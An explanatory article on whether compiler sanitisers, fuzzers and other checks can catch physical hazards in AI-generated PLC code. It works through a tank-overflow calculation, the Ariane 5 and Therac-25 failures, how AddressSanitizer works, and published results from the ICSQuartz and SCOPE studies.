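# Can sanitisers and scanners find physical-safety hazards in AI-generated controller code?

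## Controllers, their programs and the proposals to check AI-written code

A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a control program and drives actuators. PLCs run pumps, presses, conveyors and much of the machinery in a car factory. Until recently, engineers wrote all of these programs, but AI models now write some of them. Several research groups and vendors propose to check the generated code automatically before anyone loads it into a controller. They worry that a bad program can cause a hazard, meaning a state of the equipment that can injure people or damage property or the environment. How much a check can help prevent hazards depends partly on how a controller runs its program, which is very different from how a laptop runs one.

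### The controller and its scan cycle

The PLC dates from the late 1960s, when General Motors wanted an electronic replacement for the hard-wired relays that controlled its machinery. Engineers could change what a PLC did by loading a new program instead of rewiring a rack of relays. The job itself stayed the same. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes it as a control loop in which a sensor measures a physical property, the controller interprets the measurement and computes a command, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor carries out the command. Engineers use "the plant" to mean the equipment and process that the sensors measure and the actuators act on. The program and the plant form a closed loop because each one's output is the other's input.

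Take a tank that a pump fills and that users downstream gradually empty. A sensor reports the level as a percentage, and the controller can switch the pump on or off. In Structured Text, a Pascal-like language for PLCs, the program can be five lines long:

```
IF Level >= 80.0 THEN
    Pump := FALSE;
ELSIF Level <= 20.0 THEN
    Pump := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

The sign `:=` assigns a value. The program switches the pump off at 80 per cent or above and on at 20 per cent or below. In between, neither branch applies and `Pump` keeps its previous value.

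The controller runs these lines repeatedly. Each repetition is called a scan cycle and usually takes milliseconds. Rockwell Automation's *Execution Rules*, a page from a PLC maker's manual, divides the cycle into six steps. The controller scans its inputs, runs the program, processes messages from other devices, updates the outputs, saves the values it must retain, and waits until the clock starts the next cycle. The program uses stored input values instead of reading the sensors directly. Siemens controllers copy the inputs into a table, run the program on that copy, collect the results in a second table and then pass them to the physical outputs, as ManualsLib's *Cyclic Program Execution in the S7-200 PLC* explains.

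So the program always acts on slightly old readings. Suppose the cycle lasts 10 milliseconds and the level passes 80 per cent just after the controller has copied its inputs. The pump stays on for the rest of that cycle. The next cycle reads the new level, sets `Pump` to FALSE and switches the pump off at its end, so the command can come almost 20 milliseconds late. This hardly matters for a water tank, but a press ram moving at half a metre per second travels a centimetre in that time. The delay is guaranteed to stay within 20 milliseconds only while the program finishes each cycle on schedule. When a cycle overruns its set time, Rockwell Automation's controllers continue it and set an overrun flag, and the application no longer runs in real time.

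Variables also survive from one cycle to the next. Villa, Doumanidis and colleagues point out in *ICSQuartz* (2025) that the PLC initialises them once, and the program then changes them until someone switches the controller off. The tank program's behaviour at 50 per cent therefore depends on whether the level last reached 20 or 80. A test of one cycle in isolation cannot show this dependence, and it will also miss any error that takes a thousand cycles to build up.

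PLCs are one of several families of controllers. A robot controller runs a program of target positions and movements, usually written in the robot maker's own language, and computes the motion of each joint. A machine-tool controller follows a list of tool movements, traditionally written in G-code, and keeps the cutter on its path. A drone's flight controller runs firmware that estimates the craft's orientation and corrects the motor speeds many times a second, while the user typically supplies only routes and settings. One factory cell can combine different controllers, as in NIST's example of a machine controller that processes a part beside a robot controller that handles the raw stock and finished products. Most published work on checking generated controller code concerns PLCs.

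### From source text to running binary

The International Electrotechnical Commission standardises the PLC languages in IEC 61131-3. The current edition (IEC, 2025) specifies one text language, Structured Text, and two graphical languages, ladder diagram and function block diagram. A ladder diagram looks like a relay wiring diagram, while a function block diagram uses lines to connect boxes that each perform an operation. A further notation, the sequential function chart, organises a program into steps and the transitions between them. Many sources still count five languages because they include Instruction List, an assembler-like language that the current edition has dropped, and treat the sequential function chart as a language.

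An engineer writes the program in one or more of these languages in the vendor's development environment, and the vendor's compiler translates it into a binary that the controller executes. According to Villa and colleagues, the binary is typically in a vendor-specific format and contains either processor instructions or bytecode, an intermediate code that another program interprets. The engineer loads the binary onto the PLC, where the vendor's runtime software passes the sensor readings to the program and executes it once per cycle. Many hardware makers adapt a ready-made package such as Codesys rather than write a runtime from scratch.

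Verifying the Structured Text therefore checks only the source code. The controller runs the compiler's translation of it, on top of the runtime and together with the vendor's libraries, many of which arrive already compiled with only their interfaces visible. Villa and colleagues found a bug in an open-source compiler that turned source code into vulnerable programs. As far as they know, the vendors' compilers offer no way to insert the extra checks that their own testing tool relies on. The tool therefore compiles the source with an open-source compiler named RuSTy, independently of any vendor's controller, so the binary it tests differs from the one running in the factory.

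### Who uses AI to write controller code

The clearest evidence of use comes from the companies that sell the tools, so it should be treated with caution. Siemens (2025) announced an assistant for TIA Portal, its PLC development environment, that generates and modifies parts of a project by itself, including code and tests. It launched a more ambitious product, the Eigen Engineering Agent, on April 20, 2026 (*Siemens Launches the Eigen Engineering Agent*, 2026). Siemens states that over 100 companies in 19 countries piloted the agent and that it completes workflows two to five times faster than manual work, with "up to 80 percent higher solution quality". One of the pilot users, the American firm Prism Systems, used it to create, modify and import code in SCL, Siemens' version of Structured Text.

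Schneider Electric published a comparable account of its own PLC Code Generation Copilot in November 2025, which it claims cuts development time by 30 to 50 per cent. The company says its early experiments with general-purpose models produced boilerplate that ignored the hardware and was unusable in a real plant. It therefore confines the model to validated libraries, coding rules and hardware constraints, and has human experts review the output.

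Neither company gives an error rate for the generated code, and Siemens does not define "solution quality". The announcements do show that such tools are on sale and that engineers at named firms write controller code with them. Siemens also makes a claim that bears directly on safety, that the Eigen agent "validates all outputs" before an engineer sees them. It describes the agent as working step by step, evaluating its own performance against the project's requirements and repeating until the work is ready for review. The description does not mention a model of the equipment. Siemens' wording has also grown bolder. *The new AI agent doesn't just make suggestions* (2026), a June press release, presents the agent as a tool that "independently designs, programs, and monitors automation tasks". Schneider Electric insists that its tool is "not autonomous AI coding". In both companies' fuller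 accounts, though, an engineer still reviews the result.

Manufacturers' reports give less detail. The steel and engineering group thyssenkrupp planned to roll out Siemens' earlier assistant to its sites worldwide from 2025, according to All About Industries' *Optimized engineering and operations processes*, but a plan does not show how well the assistant works. Hyundai and Kia have published a more technical trial, although no language model wrote the code in it. *Simulation-Based Auto-Generated PLC Program Validation* (So, Nam and colleagues, 2025) describes software that converts flowcharts of a production process into ladder diagrams. The team ran each program on an emulated PLC connected to a 3D model of the production line, looking for collisions as well as logical faults. They applied the method in the body shop of a new plant and report significantly less programming time and fewer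 errors, but give no figures. They mention generation by a language model only as a further step. The trial is still relevant because a car maker chose to test its generator's output against a model of the equipment, even though that generator is much more predictable than a language model.

System integrators, the firms that assemble and program factory equipment, tend to be cautious about generative AI. In Control Design's *How can generative AI simplify complex PLC programming?*, Chris Gibson of the integrator A&E Engineering warns that it "can and will hallucinate" and recommends supplying it with approved libraries and machine specifications. In the same article, Aaron Dahlen, an engineer at the component distributor DigiKey, says AI tools favour Structured Text because people can copy and paste it. He prefers ladder diagrams because they make troubleshooting easier. In the trade article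 *AI-Generated Code*, Armenta notes that code may compile without doing what the engineer intended, and that a program may work well under normal conditions but fail at the first exception. He recommends that engineers simulate the logic and test interlocks (conditions that block an action unless it is safe), communication failures and unusual operating sequences, and he leaves the responsibility with the engineer.

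In December 2025 nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, issued joint guidance on AI in industrial control, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. It says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. The guidance is mainly about AI that works inside a plant's control system while the plant runs. A model that writes a PLC program finishes its work before the machine starts, and the program it produces is fixed, so people can check it beforehand. The agencies' warning still seems to apply if the model also chose the trip levels or decided which interlocks the program needs.

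### Two meanings of "sanitise"

Proposals to "sanitise" AI-written code can mean two unrelated things. One comes from web security, where sanitising means cleaning data before another program receives it. The security organisation OWASP lists failure to do this among its ten main risks for applications built on language models. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* gives examples such as an application that passes a model's answer straight to a system shell, which executes it as a command, or one that runs a model's database query unchecked and loses every table. OWASP advises treating the model like any other user and validating whatever it sends. A filter of this sort for controller code would examine the program's text without running it, and might reject a program that calls a forbidden function or writes to an address outside its allotted range.

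In compiler engineering, a sanitiser inserts checks into a program when it is built, so that the program reports certain execution errors when it runs. The best-known example, LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, combines a compiler module that adds the checks with a run-time library that supports them. It detects errors such as access beyond the end of an array or use of memory that the program has already released, and it typically halves the program's speed. It can report an error only if a run reaches the faulty instruction, so somebody has to supply inputs that lead there.

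Both fields call their tools "sanitisers", but in work on testing controller code the word means the compiler-based kind. "Output validation" is broader and covers any check on a model's output, here controller code, before someone uses it. Examples include text filters and overnight test runs with a sanitiser switched on.

### From generated source to running machine

The proposed checks fall into a rough order, from the moment the model delivers its source to the moment the machine moves:

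1. The compiler rejects source that breaks the grammar or the type rules of the language.
2. A scanner examines the code without running it and reports suspect patterns or violations of coding rules.
3. A sanitiser adds its checks to a test build, and a fuzzer, a tool that generates test inputs in great numbers, runs that build in search of an error, as Villa and colleagues do for Structured Text.
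4. A model checker or a theorem prover tries to prove that a model of the program, sometimes joined to a model of the plant, can never break a stated rule; research systems such as LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC, both of which *PLCWorld* (2026) cites, attach a verification step to the AI that writes the code.
5. A simulator runs the program in closed loop with a software model of the equipment, which is how So and colleagues looked for collisions and how the benchmark in *PLCWorld* tests AI-written programs.
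6. On a test bench, engineers run the compiled program on a real controller whose inputs and outputs lead to a simulated plant, an arrangement known as hardware in the loop.
7. Once the machine is running, a guard such as an independent limit switch or a safety threshold overrides the program when it goes wrong.

A project may skip or repeat stages, and a tool that writes code can use the error messages from one stage in its next attempt. The stages may also test different versions of the program. A scanner may examine only the source text, a fuzzer may run a desktop build of it, and bench testing may be the first stage that runs the vendor's binary on the vendor's hardware.

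"Validates all outputs" could refer to almost any of the first five stages, and a pass means something very different at each. A reader assessing a check therefore needs to know which failures a pass excludes, and under which assumptions. Excluding a failure is harder than finding one. A fuzzer has found an error as soon as it crashes the program, but a whole night without a crash excludes errors only for the inputs it tried. If the tank program compiles, and the compiler is correct, then the program uses no undeclared variable and never compares a number with a truth value. But the five lines above would still compile with TRUE and FALSE swapped, and the pump would then run when the tank is full.

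## What a physical hazard is, and why the binary alone does not contain it

A hazard is a state of the plant that can do harm, such as a tank filled past its brim or a press closing on somebody's hand. Definitions vary in scope. The handbook of STPA, a method of hazard analysis, counts any system state that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions, according to extracts that the open-source Eclipse Foundation has published. Its example losses range from death to the loss of customer satisfaction. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), part of a proposal for the EU's machinery law, count only sources of injury or damage to health.

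On either definition, the damage happens in the physical world. Software sends signals, and the equipment does the harm. In her 2020 Communications of the ACM column, *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, Nancy Leveson points out that software cannot catch fire or explode. She concludes that nobody can assure anything about a system's safety by examining its software alone.

A hazard is also different from a bug, which is a departure from what the programmer intended. Many bugs are harmless, and a program that does what its author intended can still flood a building. A hazard also needs no attacker, unlike a security vulnerability, which is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. The two can overlap. *Rampo* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2024) uses the term "cyber-kinetic vulnerabilities" for weaknesses in control code that can lead to dangerous physical behaviour.

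A hazard is also different from a failure to do the task. A program that never opens a tank's inlet valve fails at its task, but the empty tank harms nobody unless, for example, it supplies the fire sprinklers. Leveson gives the opposite example of a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while polluting its surroundings. *PLCWorld* therefore scores task success and safety violations separately.

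### The closed loop in equations

Three equations describe a program and its plant running together. The letter k numbers the scan cycles:

```
(c[k+1], u[k]) = G(c[k], y[k])          the program
x[k+1]         = F(x[k], u[k], w[k])    the plant
y[k+1]         = H(x[k+1])              the sensors
```

Here y is the sensor readings, u is the outputs, and c is the program state, meaning the variables that persist from one scan to the next. The plant state x includes the water level and the valve position, and w represents outside influences, such as an operator's commands or how much water users draw. In each scan, the program G computes outputs from the readings and its own state, the plant responds according to F, and the sensors turn the new plant state into new readings according to H.

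*PLCWorld* uses equations of this form. Tsujio and colleagues leave out c, which works if the controller's outputs depend only on the latest readings. The pump program with separate start and stop levels needs c.

A safety rule about the plant is then a set of forbidden values of x. For a tank 2.00 metres high, the set contains every state in which the water would stand above 2.00 metres. The program and plant together satisfy this rule if no combination of permitted starting state and outside influences can bring x into the forbidden set. Timing rules work the same way if x includes a clock.

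The equations describe the plant only once per scan, and a fast machine could enter and leave a forbidden position between scans. *HyPLC* (Garcia, Mitsch and Platzer) describes the plant's motion between scans with differential equations and requires the rule to hold throughout.

The binary determines G. It does not contain F, H or the forbidden set.

### One program, two tanks

Suppose an operator opens an inlet valve to fill a tank 2.00 metres high, and the program has to shut it in time:

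```
IF Level >= 1.80 THEN
    InletValve := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

The scan period is 0.1 seconds. The valve takes 5 seconds to close, and its flow falls steadily from full to zero in that time. Nothing flows out of the tank. In tank A, full inflow raises the level by 0.02 metres per second.

The level can pass 1.80 metres just after a reading, so the order to close may come one scan period late. The water rises by 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 metres in that time. While the valve closes, the inflow averages half its full rate, which adds 0.02 × 5 / 2 = 0.05 metres. The level peaks at about 1.852 metres, almost 15 centimetres below the brim. In general, with s for the level at which the program orders the valve shut, r for the rate of rise at full inflow, T for the scan period and C for the closing time:

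```
peak = s + r × (T + C/2)
```

Tank B is just as high but has a fifth of the floor area, so the same inflow raises its level by 0.10 metres per second. The level would peak at 1.80 + 0.10 × 2.6 = 2.06 metres, which is above the brim. The tank starts to overflow about two and a half seconds after the valve begins to close, when the valve is still roughly half open. It spills 60 litres for every square metre of its floor.

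These figures don't include the second scan period of delay that a controller can add by writing its outputs at the end of the cycle. With that delay, the peaks are 1.854 metres in tank A and 2.07 metres in tank B. Tank A is still safe and tank B still overflows, although both controllers run the same binary.

Requirements engineering, the study of what a system has to achieve, has terms for this difference. In *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separated requirements, specifications and domain knowledge. For the tank, the requirement is that no water goes over the brim. The specification is that the program orders the valve shut at 1.80 metres. The domain knowledge is the set of facts that hold whatever the program does, such as how fast the water rises and how long the valve takes to close. The program meets its specification in both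 tanks, but in tank B the specification and the facts together do not satisfy the requirement.

Engineers who run fuel depots already make this kind of calculation. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, UK guidance written after the overflow and explosion at the Buncefield depot in 2005, bases the spacing between a tank's alarm levels on the time needed to detect a rising level and stop it. Under this guidance, operators should use the worst combination of filling rate and response time, either for each tank or for a whole group. With the group approach, a single limit of 1.74 metres would protect both tanks A and B, but whoever chooses that limit has to know about tank B.

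Machines with moving parts show the same dependence. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, opening an interlocked guard must stop the dangerous movement. If an operator could reach the danger zone before the movement ends, the guard must also stay locked until the risk has gone. So a program's stop command is enough only if the blade or drum stops coasting before an operator could reach it.

### The argument for a rule and a plant model

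The two tanks lead to an argument about what any checker needs:

1. Whether a program causes a hazard depends on the plant as well as on the code.
2. A checker that examines only the code has the same input for tank A and tank B. It therefore returns the same verdict for both, and one of the two verdicts is wrong.
3. To be right about both tanks, a checker needs a rule that says which plant states are forbidden, and a model of the plant that shows whether the program can reach them.
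4. Its verdict is then only as good as the rule and the model.

Whether a software error harms people can depend on the plant. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a software error implicated in the deaths of patients treated with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, in Tyler, Texas. The Therac-20 contained the same error, but its hardware interlocks mitigated the consequences.

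A checker that avoided the second step by rejecting every program that might be dangerous somewhere would reject nearly every useful control program, because almost any program would do harm in some plant. It would prevent the overflow in tank B, but it would also reject the safe installation in tank A.

A more sensible checker could return a conditional verdict that an engineer could use, for instance that the program is safe for any 2.00-metre tank with a five-second valve, provided the level rises by less than about 7.7 centimetres per second. To work this out, the checker needs the height of the brim and an equation for how the level responds to the valve. With these, it already has a safety rule and a plant model in which only the rate of rise is unspecified.

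A checker could perhaps infer the type of plant from the code, but not all of its physical details. A person or an AI model that reads `Level` and `InletValve` will think of a tank, but the names do not give its floor area. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, had this problem with a demonstration plant that sorts metal discs by colour. They gave an AI model the list of inputs and outputs, the table of signal names and existing program fragments. They still had to explain where the disc magazines stood, which sensor value meant that a magazine was loaded, and which way the belt ran. They say that AI agents can often write correct code only when the agents have information about the real plant, but they have not yet measured the effect.

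Tsujio and colleagues note that widely used programs such as angr, which work out the possible paths through a binary, do not find hazards of this kind because they do not analyse a model of the physical system. Their own tool also starts from the binary, but its users must supply a model of the physics and a formula for the behaviour they want to avoid.

Work by Garcia and colleagues shows why the quality of the plant model matters. They combined simplified code from a water treatment testbed with equations for the water levels. The testbed's engineers had chosen the valve's trigger levels by experiment. When the model put no limits on the flow rates, they found cases in which a tank could overflow or run dry. They then added a condition that shuts the inlet valve when one more scan of inflow would take the level past its limit, and proved the revised program safe.

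The proof is correct for the valve in the equations, which shuts instantly. With the valve that takes five seconds to shut, the new condition would wait until the level passed 1.998 metres in tank A and 1.99 metres in tank B, and both tanks would overflow. The original program was safe in tank A, so relying on the proof to replace it would have made that tank unsafe.

### Code that looks wrong on any machine

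Some code seems dangerous whatever it controls, which would count against the claim that a hazard always depends on the plant. Endless loops are a good test. Here is another attempt at the filling program:

```
WHILE Level < 1.80 DO
    InletValve := TRUE;
END_WHILE;
```

On a controller that works from stored inputs, `Level` cannot change during a scan. If the level is below 1.80 metres when the loop starts, the loop never ends. A reviewer can recognise this as an error without knowing anything about the tank.

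An endless loop is always a program error, but whether it creates a physical hazard depends on the plant. If the controller writes its outputs only after the program finishes, a closed valve never receives the command to open, and the tank stays as it was. A valve that was already open may stay open until the tank overflows. Or a watchdog, a timer that stops a program when it runs too long, may switch off the outputs and let a spring shut the valve.

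Even whether an execution error occurs can depend on the plant, as it did on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket's guidance unit used practically the same software as the one on Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight, so the number became too large to convert. Both the active unit and its backup shut down, and about 40 seconds into the launch sequence the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

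An analysis of the code had flagged seven variables that could cause such an error. The engineers protected four but not the other three, which they reasoned were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Predicting that the conversion would fail required knowing the rocket's trajectory as well as the code.

The error might also have been harmless. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off, and the Board blamed the loss partly on a specification that required the processor to shut down after any such error.

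A program might set `MotorForward` and `MotorReverse` to TRUE in the same scan. In a common arrangement, each output closes a heavy switch that connects the motor for one direction, and closing both switches short-circuits the supply. *PLCWorld* counts conflicting outputs among its safety violations. A reader can spot the mistake in the source code only because the names show that both outputs go to one motor. In the binary they may be two unnamed bits, and on another machine the same bits could run separate fans. Even with one motor, a mechanical link that keeps both switches from closing at once would remove the danger.

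Somebody therefore has to state that these two outputs must never be on together. A checker can then look for a sequence of inputs that makes the program switch on both, without needing a model of the motor.

This approach can produce false alarms. Suppose a carriage runs between two end switches, and the program drives it forward when the left switch is on and backward when the right one is on. The checker will report a violation for the case where both switches are on, although the carriage cannot be at both ends at once. The warning is still useful if a switch can stick, because both switches could then be on together.

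### Four kinds of failure

A hazard depends on the plant in all of these cases, but a checker can find some dangerous errors without a plant model. It is useful to sort failures by what a checker needs in order to find them:

| Failure | Example | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime fault: an error in execution itself | The filling loop never ends | The code |
| Breach of an output rule, which concerns the controller's outputs alone | The program drives a motor forward and in reverse at once | The code and the rule |
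| Breach of a plant rule, which concerns the state of the plant | The water in tank B passes the brim | The code, the rule and a plant model |
| Unlisted hazard: a danger that nobody has written down as a rule | A fast valve bursts the pipe that feeds the tank | Somebody to identify the danger first |

One mistake can belong in several rows. For example, a write outside an array is a runtime fault, and it leads to a breach of the plant rule if it replaces the 1.80 in the filling program with a larger number. A sanitiser could catch the faulty write without any information about the tank.

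An obvious repair to tank B could burst the pipe. If the valve closes in 3 seconds instead of 5, the level peaks at 1.96 metres and the program passes a check against the level rule. But *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* warns that some transfers need a slower shutdown, because rapid closure can send damaging pressure surges through the pipelines upstream. Without a written pressure limit, the check does not cover surges. Once an engineer adds that limit as a plant rule, the plant model has to include the pipe. Hazard analysis methods such as STPA are designed to find these missing rules.

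Leveson considers missing or unsafe requirements the main problem. She says that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen involved an incorrect implementation of "correct, complete, and safe requirements". But she and Turner wrote in 1993 that coding errors played a part in the Therac-25 accidents, so those accidents fit her later statement only if the machine's requirements were deficient too. Her cases may also be a poor guide to how often AI-written code will contain runtime faults, since AI models may make a different mix of mistakes from human programmers. Still, they give a reason to doubt that removing coding errors would remove most hazards.

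### Settings outside the binary

Knowing the tank and the valve is still not enough, because engineers decide many of the relevant details outside the program, including the wiring. The program sets an output to FALSE to shut the valve, but some valves open when they lose their signal. If a technician fits one of these, the same binary opens the inlet at 1.80 metres. The EU's Machinery Regulation treats faulty connections as a separate risk. It requires manufacturers to make dangerous misconnections impossible by design or, failing that, to mark the parts with information on how to connect them.

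Incorrect sensor scaling can do as much damage. Suppose the level sensor measures from 0 to 2.50 metres, but someone has configured the controller's input for 0 to 2.00. Every reading is then a fifth too low. When the water reaches the brim, the program reads 1.60 metres, so it never closes the valve, and even tank A overflows. In Kersting and Benndorf's sorting plant, users can likewise adjust how much reflected light makes a sensor respond to a disc, which changes what a TRUE in the program means.

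Sensors can also fail after being installed correctly. At Buncefield, the gauge on one tank stopped registering the rising level while fuel kept flowing in. The high-level alarm relied on the same gauge and never sounded.

Operators can often adjust a program's set points, the target or limit values it works to, from a screen. If the 1.80 is an adjustable set point and somebody raises it to 1.95 to store more water, tank A's peak becomes 2.002 metres, just over the brim. The scan period is also adjustable. In the testbed code that Garcia and colleagues analysed, it is set in a configuration block separate from the program's logic.

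The electronic drive that powers a motor also has its own settings, including how quickly it slows the motor down. If a press ram is moving at half a metre per second and the drive brings it steadily to rest in 0.2 seconds, the ram travels 5 centimetres after the stop command. If a technician lengthens the stopping time to 2 seconds to reduce wear, the ram travels 50 centimetres. A check that used the shorter time no longer applies, even though the program has not changed.

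## What sanitisers detect in control code

Sanitisers find runtime faults, mostly memory errors. PLC programs can contain these errors because Structured Text, like C, does not reliably stop a program from reading or writing past the end of an array. Villa and colleagues list other causes, such as pointers that a program can reassign freely and vendor functions like `SysMemCpy`, which copies memory without checking that the data fits.

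### How AddressSanitizer works

Konstantin Serebryany and three colleagues at Google described LLVM's AddressSanitizer in 2012. The tool records which bytes of memory the program may use and adds code that checks this record before each read or write.

The record, known as shadow memory, takes up an eighth of the address space. One shadow byte describes eight consecutive bytes of ordinary memory. A value of 0 means that the program may use all eight, and a value k from 1 to 7 means that it may use only the first k. A negative value forbids all eight. The added code finds the right shadow byte with a short calculation:

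```
shadow address = (address >> 3) + offset
```

Here `>> 3` divides the address by eight and drops the remainder. The offset is a constant that puts the shadow memory in a region nothing else occupies.

The tool also places guard zones, typically 32 bytes or more, around arrays and other variables and marks them as forbidden. Suppose a program stores its last ten one-byte readings in an array that starts at address 4096. The first eight bytes have a shadow value of 0. The last two belong to the next group of eight, which has a shadow value of 2, and a guard zone follows. A counting error then makes the program write an eleventh reading to address 4106. That address is two bytes into the second group, so the write needs the group's first three bytes to be accessible. Only two are, so the check fails.

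The program then prints a report and stops. *Finding memory bugs with AddressSanitizer*, by Prado, includes an example report that gives the type of error, the line of source code that caused it and the line that allocated the memory. The report also locates the faulty access "0 bytes to the right" of a 12-byte region, which means just past its end. A programmer or an AI model can usually start repairing the code from this information.

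The checks made a set of standard benchmark programs run 73 per cent longer on average. They also miss a write that jumps over the guard zone and lands in another variable, because the program is allowed to use that variable. Overflows between neighbouring variables may be a bigger problem in control code. AddressSanitizer puts its guard zones around whole objects. The RuSTy compiler that Villa and colleagues use groups a program's inputs and outputs into one structure, so an overflow from an array into the next variable of that structure would probably cross no guard zone.

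Other sanitisers look for different errors. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports operations whose result the language leaves undefined, such as some integer overflows, and MemorySanitizer reports reads of memory the program has never set, as *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) explains. ThreadSanitizer, from Google's *sanitizers* project, detects data races, in which two parts of a program access the same data at once without coordination and at least one changes it. These tools are mainly for C and similar languages, and Villa and colleagues brought only AddressSanitizer to Structured Text. All of these sanitisers can miss an endless loop, so a tester also needs a time limit.

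A sanitiser checks only the instructions that a run reaches, so it does not report a faulty write in the branch that handles a broken sensor until a test simulates that failure. It also normally needs the source code. Other tools add checks to the finished binary, but in 2012 Serebryany and his colleagues knew of none that could find out-of-bounds accesses among global variables or within the stack, which holds local variables. Binary tools did better on the heap, from which programs request memory as they run. Standard Structured Text cannot request memory this way, so these tools were weakest where a control program keeps its data.

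### Fuzzing a program that remembers

A fuzzer generates the inputs for these runs. *CuFuzz* (2026), a paper on testing code for graphics processors, describes how the popular fuzzer AFL++ chooses them. The AFL++ compiler adds code to the program that records which paths each run takes. The fuzzer then discards inputs that reveal no new path and concentrates on variations of the rest. With AddressSanitizer on, a small overflow that would otherwise go unnoticed ends the run, so the fuzzer can record it.

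Most fuzzers treat each input as a separate test. This suits a program that opens an image file, but not a PLC program, whose variables keep their values from one scan to the next. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) points out that a behavioural test therefore has to specify the sequence of inputs, the starting values, the passage of time and the scans to observe.

ICSQuartz, a fuzzer built by Villa and colleagues, keeps the program's variables after each scan and applies the next input to them. If a scan changes none of the variables, ICSQuartz normally treats the program as unresponsive, resets it and begins a new sequence. It also limits the number of scans, since some programs would otherwise never be reset. Many control programs finish a task and then wait for a particular signal before starting again, so ICSQuartz sometimes returns a random byte of the input to its initial value,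 which may produce that signal. After a crash, an engineer can replay the whole sequence of inputs that led to it.

The team extended RuSTy to insert AddressSanitizer's checks and to track which branches of the program have run. They also replaced vendor functions with C equivalents. They acknowledge that a replacement could hide an error or create a new one if it behaves differently from the vendor's version.

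They tested ICSQuartz on 116 programs. Sixty-three came from OSCAT, a set of open-source libraries that engineers use on many makes of PLC. The other 53 were synthetic programs with deliberate errors, including 12 that the team wrote to contain errors that depend on earlier scans. On 17 of the synthetic programs they compared their fuzzer with two older ones. FieldFuzz sends its inputs over a network to the Codesys runtime, and ICSFuzz takes over the part of the runtime that delivers inputs on a physical PLC. The averages were:

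| Fuzzer | Hardware | Inputs per second | Seconds to first crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSQuartz | Desktop-type processor | 15,329 | 0.02 |
| FieldFuzz | Desktop-type processor | 565 | 41 |
| ICSFuzz | PLC processor | 68 | 232 |

Part of the lead over ICSFuzz comes from the faster processor, although not having to run on the PLC is one of the advantages of the new approach. Results also varied widely around the average. ICSQuartz ran less than five times as fast as FieldFuzz on six of the 17 programs, and it was slower on a seventh.

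The results on the 12 programs with scan-dependent errors are more informative. The team ran each fuzzer ten times on each program. ICSQuartz found the error in 113 of the 120 runs, FieldFuzz in nine, AFL++ in six and ICSFuzz in none. A version of ICSQuartz that reset the program after a fixed number of scans, and lacked the special ways of changing inputs, succeeded once. ICSQuartz's lead may be smaller on ordinary code, since the team designed these programs to show why state matters. Even so, the results give little reason to think a conventional fuzzer is good enough for a PLC.

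### What it found in real libraries

Twenty-five of the 63 OSCAT programs crashed within an hour of fuzzing. Many of the crashes had little to do with OSCAT and came instead from the compiler bug or from RuSTy's own text functions, which halt the program when they receive non-ASCII characters.

One crash did reveal a flaw in the library. The function `MONTH_TO_STRING` takes a month number and a language number and returns the month's name. It checks whether the language number is too large but not whether it is negative. Each language takes up 132 bytes, so the lowest possible number, −32,768, makes the function read memory more than four million bytes away from the table of names. ICSQuartz found the flaw after 24 seconds. The team reproduced the error on a real PLC with the vendor's own compiler, and the OSCAT developers fixed it in October 2024. As far as the team knows, this was the first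 publicly catalogued vulnerability in Structured Text code.

Neither of the older fuzzers found the flaw. The team thinks this is because those fuzzers rely on the operating system to detect bad memory accesses, and it detects only those outside the memory assigned to the program. The case is good evidence that a sanitiser helps fuzzers find flaws they would otherwise miss. It is much weaker evidence about physical safety, because the faulty function returns text. An attacker might use the flaw to read confidential data, but only an unusual program would let a wrong month name cause a physical hazard such as an overflowing tank.

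### Leaving the checks on in a running plant

Sanitisers are normally used for testing. *Sanitizers (ASan/MSan/TSan)*, a page in the documentation of the compiler project IREE, advises developers to enable them only while debugging because they slow programs down so much. Some researchers have still tried to keep them on in controllers in operation, since an attacker may send inputs that no tester thought of.

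The main difficulty is time. A PLC has to finish each scan within its set cycle time, so the condition is

```
scan time with checks ≤ cycle time
```

In *SCOPE*, Chekole, Ochoa and Chattopadhyay (2020) tested whether two systems could meet it. One was modelled on SWaT, a working water purification plant for security research, and the other on SecUTS, a testbed for metro control systems. They compiled the controller software with AddressSanitizer and the operating system with KASan, its counterpart for the Linux kernel. They also added their own mechanism, which skips a faulty instruction instead of stopping the program.

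On the water system, the average scan time rose from 273 to 522 microseconds, an overhead of 91.02 per cent. On the metro system it rose from 254 to 471 microseconds, or 85.49 per cent. Even the slowest of 50,000 scans finished well within the limit on both systems, taking 4.3 of the 10 milliseconds allowed on the water system and 4.1 of the 30 allowed on the metro system.

These systems had time to run the checks because their programs were small. The water program originally used less than 3 per cent of its cycle on average. A program that already needs 6 of its 10 milliseconds would take about 11.5 with the same overhead and miss its deadline. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) describes how a watchdog on some controllers then aborts the scan, so the checks could stop the controller. Measuring fifty thousand scans also cannot rule out a slower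 one.

Chekole and colleagues ran these tests on open copies of the original systems' controllers, because compiling firmware with AddressSanitizer requires source code that the commercial vendors do not release. They built the copies with OpenPLC, an open-source controller, on Raspberry Pi computers, and imitated details such as the processor speed, the inputs and outputs, and the cycle time. They left instrumenting binaries to future work.

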